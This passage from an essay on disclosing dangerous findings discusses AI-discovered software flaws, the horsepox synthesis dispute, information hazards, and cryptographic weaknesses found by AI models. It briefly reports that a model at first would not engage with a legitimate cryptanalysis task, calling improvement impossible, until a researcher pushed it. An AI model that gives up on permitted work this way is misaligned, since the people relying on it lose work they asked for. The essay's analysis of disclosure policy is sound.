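The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, which is good evidence against the fear that publishing more leads to more attacks. The evidence that the disclosures prevented attacks is weaker. Mosk thinks the firms found flaws before attackers could. Rescorla would want to know whether attackers would ever have found them. If attackers would have found them in 2027 or 2028, the benefit is real but hasn't had time to appear.

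Companies pay independent researchers for each flaw they report, and the selected firms' access to the model also changed where those researchers looked. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. These defenders substituted one target for another, which may have helped firms without the model.

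Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports similar findings from the security company VulnCheck, which traced 1,061 published flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack had fallen from 120 days to 80.

By then Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Some of the rest may be false alarms or still under embargo, but others may be waiting to be fixed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue. If a team receives 50 valid reports a week and can fix 40, it will have 520 unrepaired flaws after a year. Each new report then lengthens the list of known flaws without making anyone safer, and anyone who steals the list will learn about all 520.

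### Why software is a special case

Disclosure may not be right for other research, even if it usually is for software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security without checking that the same conditions applied. They identified several factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

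The rediscovery studies were attempts to measure whether people would get the knowledge anyway. Publishing a flaw adds little risk if attackers would soon find it themselves, but it also brings little benefit if the maker would soon find it too.

Attackers and defenders may also differ in how well they can use published research. A scientific paper on lock design may be useless to a burglar but very useful to a manufacturer with a laboratory. Language models could narrow that gap by explaining the paper to the burglar, so a paper that was safe when only experts could apply it may become less safe later.

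The decision also depends on how many more people would work on a solution if they knew about the problem. A flaw in a popular program attracts volunteers and the maker's own staff, but a weakness that affects everyone a little may attract nobody, because no company is responsible for it.

A solution also has to exist. People can rewrite software, but not the human immune system. Scientists may be able to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen, but this takes months or years and sometimes fails. Social weaknesses can be just as hard to fix. If someone publishes a better way to imitate voices, a bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but a grandmother will still tend to trust a caller who sounds like her grandson.

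Finally, the solution has to reach the people who need it. A phone can download a fix overnight at almost no cost. Manufacturing a vaccine for billions of people is much harder, and some will refuse it. Fixing Blaze's lock weakness was more like distributing a vaccine than updating a phone, because each building's owner had to pay for new hardware.

This helps explain why the AI-designed DNA sequences were easier to handle than most dangerous biology. The weakness was in screening software, so its developers could patch it, and the researchers put the sensitive data under managed access. If they had instead discovered a new way to make a virus more dangerous, there might have been no similar fix.

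### The horsepox dispute

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't known to be a serious danger to people, and Lederman's company wanted to use it to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. But it is related to the smallpox virus, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the remaining samples of smallpox.

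The paper's defenders said that it revealed little. Scientists had already made poliovirus and then rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, so experts expected that somebody could make a poxvirus. The journal's committee on research that could be misused decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Evans thought governments needed to accept that making a poxvirus was now possible and prepare for it.

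Critics, including Tom Inglesby, Gregory Koblentz and Kevin Esvelt, replied that expecting something to be possible is different from having an example to follow. Poxviruses are much larger and more complicated than poliovirus, so the earlier work left practical problems that the horsepox team had to solve. Publicity could also make smallpox occur to people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of it. Koblentz also questioned the work's benefit, because safer smallpox vaccines were already available or in development.

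"Attackers have easier ways" is a weak argument here because hardly any of the easier ways to kill people could start a worldwide epidemic of a disease to which most people now have no immunity. The defenders needed to show, more narrowly, that other people could already do *this* with about as much effort as they would need after reading the paper. Earlier work on smaller viruses only partly supports that claim.

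People defending against smallpox did learn that the danger had become practical, which was useful. But governments and DNA companies could have learned this from a private briefing, or from an announcement that left out the methods. Shevlane and Dafoe's last two factors also count against full publication. Countries stock smallpox vaccine, but they have far fewer doses than people, and distributing them would take time that an epidemic might not allow. I think the critics had the better case against publishing the methods, though nobody has shown that the paper helped an attacker.

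It is also worrying that the paper was published after two other journals had rejected it, though not necessarily because their editors thought it dangerous. Suppose three journals would each independently reject a dangerous paper 80% of the time. If it can be submitted to them in turn, the chance that one publishes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2018 that horsepox might be an example.

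### Information that is dangerous because it is true

An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term and distinguished several kinds. Detailed data can be dangerous, but so can an idea without details, or attention drawn to one known idea among many. The thief who reads about the warehouse's famous lock and then notices the side door is an example of the last kind, because he has learned only where to look.

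Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biosecurity rules were poorly suited to risks from information, because they mostly control materials such as virus samples, which a laboratory can lock up and count, unlike copies of a paper. They recommended thinking about the danger before doing an experiment, estimating how much the result would help both good and bad actors, and choosing the form of disclosure that most favours the good ones.

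Asking before the experiment matters because the choices are worse afterward. Once the horsepox team had its result, withholding it would have denied the scientists credit for their work, and several colleagues already knew about it. A funder who had doubts at the start could have asked for a different way to develop the vaccine.

Secrecy can also be a mistake. One of their cases was a botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison, that researchers reported in 2013 as a new type. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin did work, so the danger was smaller than they had thought. Withholding the sequence had made that harder for others to discover.

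A finding can be too dangerous to publish but important enough that outsiders should still check it. Sharing the toxin finding with a few outside laboratories would have helped. But someone has to choose the laboratories, and the finders may prefer colleagues who agree with them.

### Three weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 AI found weaknesses in cryptography that called for very different decisions about disclosure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had halved the effective key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness.

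Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published the details the following month. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using it, so the marginal risk of publication was close to zero. An analyst who ranked weaknesses by the harm they could do that summer would have put this one last, but finding it was still valuable because governments and companies might otherwise have spent years installing HAWK and then years replacing it.

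The second case concerns 1024-bit RSA keys, which some people still use. In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with keys of this size. One affects older protections for signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once. In September Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to break an 896-bit key set as a public challenge. He said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of data-centre processors.

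The new results may add little for an organisation that has such a fleet and wants one particular key. They could add more for an attacker who wants thousands of keys, just as learning to pick a lock is more worthwhile for a thief with several warehouses to rob. Whether smaller groups can now afford an attack depends on costs that can't be determined from a general announcement.

Defenders also learned little from the publication. Under American standards, federal agencies were supposed to stop using 1024-bit keys for signatures after 2013, and longer keys have been available for decades. Some people still rely on the short ones because they haven't paid attention, and the announcement may persuade them to act. The rest have equipment that is hard to change, and they need money and time to change it.

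The discoveries behind the NSA's December notice are more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described them in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Like the US agencies, they saw no immediate threat to the public, and they said the new post-quantum standards weren't affected.

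The usual objection to secrecy is weaker here than it is for software. A maker can't repair a program without knowing what is wrong with it, but the replacement for this cryptography already exists. Defenders need to know that they should hurry and which standards to move to, and they can learn both from the statement. The details would help attackers much more than they would help a bank that is already replacing its encryption.

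Rival laboratories still learn from the announcement that a search can succeed. Anthropic's account from July suggests that this knowledge matters. When its researchers asked Claude to improve an attack on a weakened version of another cipher, the model at first wouldn't engage with the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up too early, it kept looking and found one. A human team might also search harder after reading that two companies had succeeded.

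Outsiders can't check the companies' claims either. Organisations may spend money on a rushed change if the weaknesses are less serious than they sound, or people may keep sending secrets they should have held back if the weaknesses are more serious. The government's involvement provides some check, but intelligence agencies have a reason to value weaknesses nobody else knows about.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that slowing the research itself is different. Mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause could let adversaries make them first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses,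 though her argument doesn't depend on that.

Her distinction seems right to me as long as the finders can keep a secret. Once a weakness is in a company's files, it can be stolen. If a laboratory is years ahead and has poor security, its research could make the attack happen sooner. If others are close behind, stopping the research mainly means losing the warning. Two companies found weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that others may be close, although it's unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses were the same.

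The secret has to last until the slowest organisations have moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable allows organisations until 2035. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone hostile discovers the weaknesses, the secret has about an 89% chance of lasting six months but only about a 13% chance of lasting nine years.
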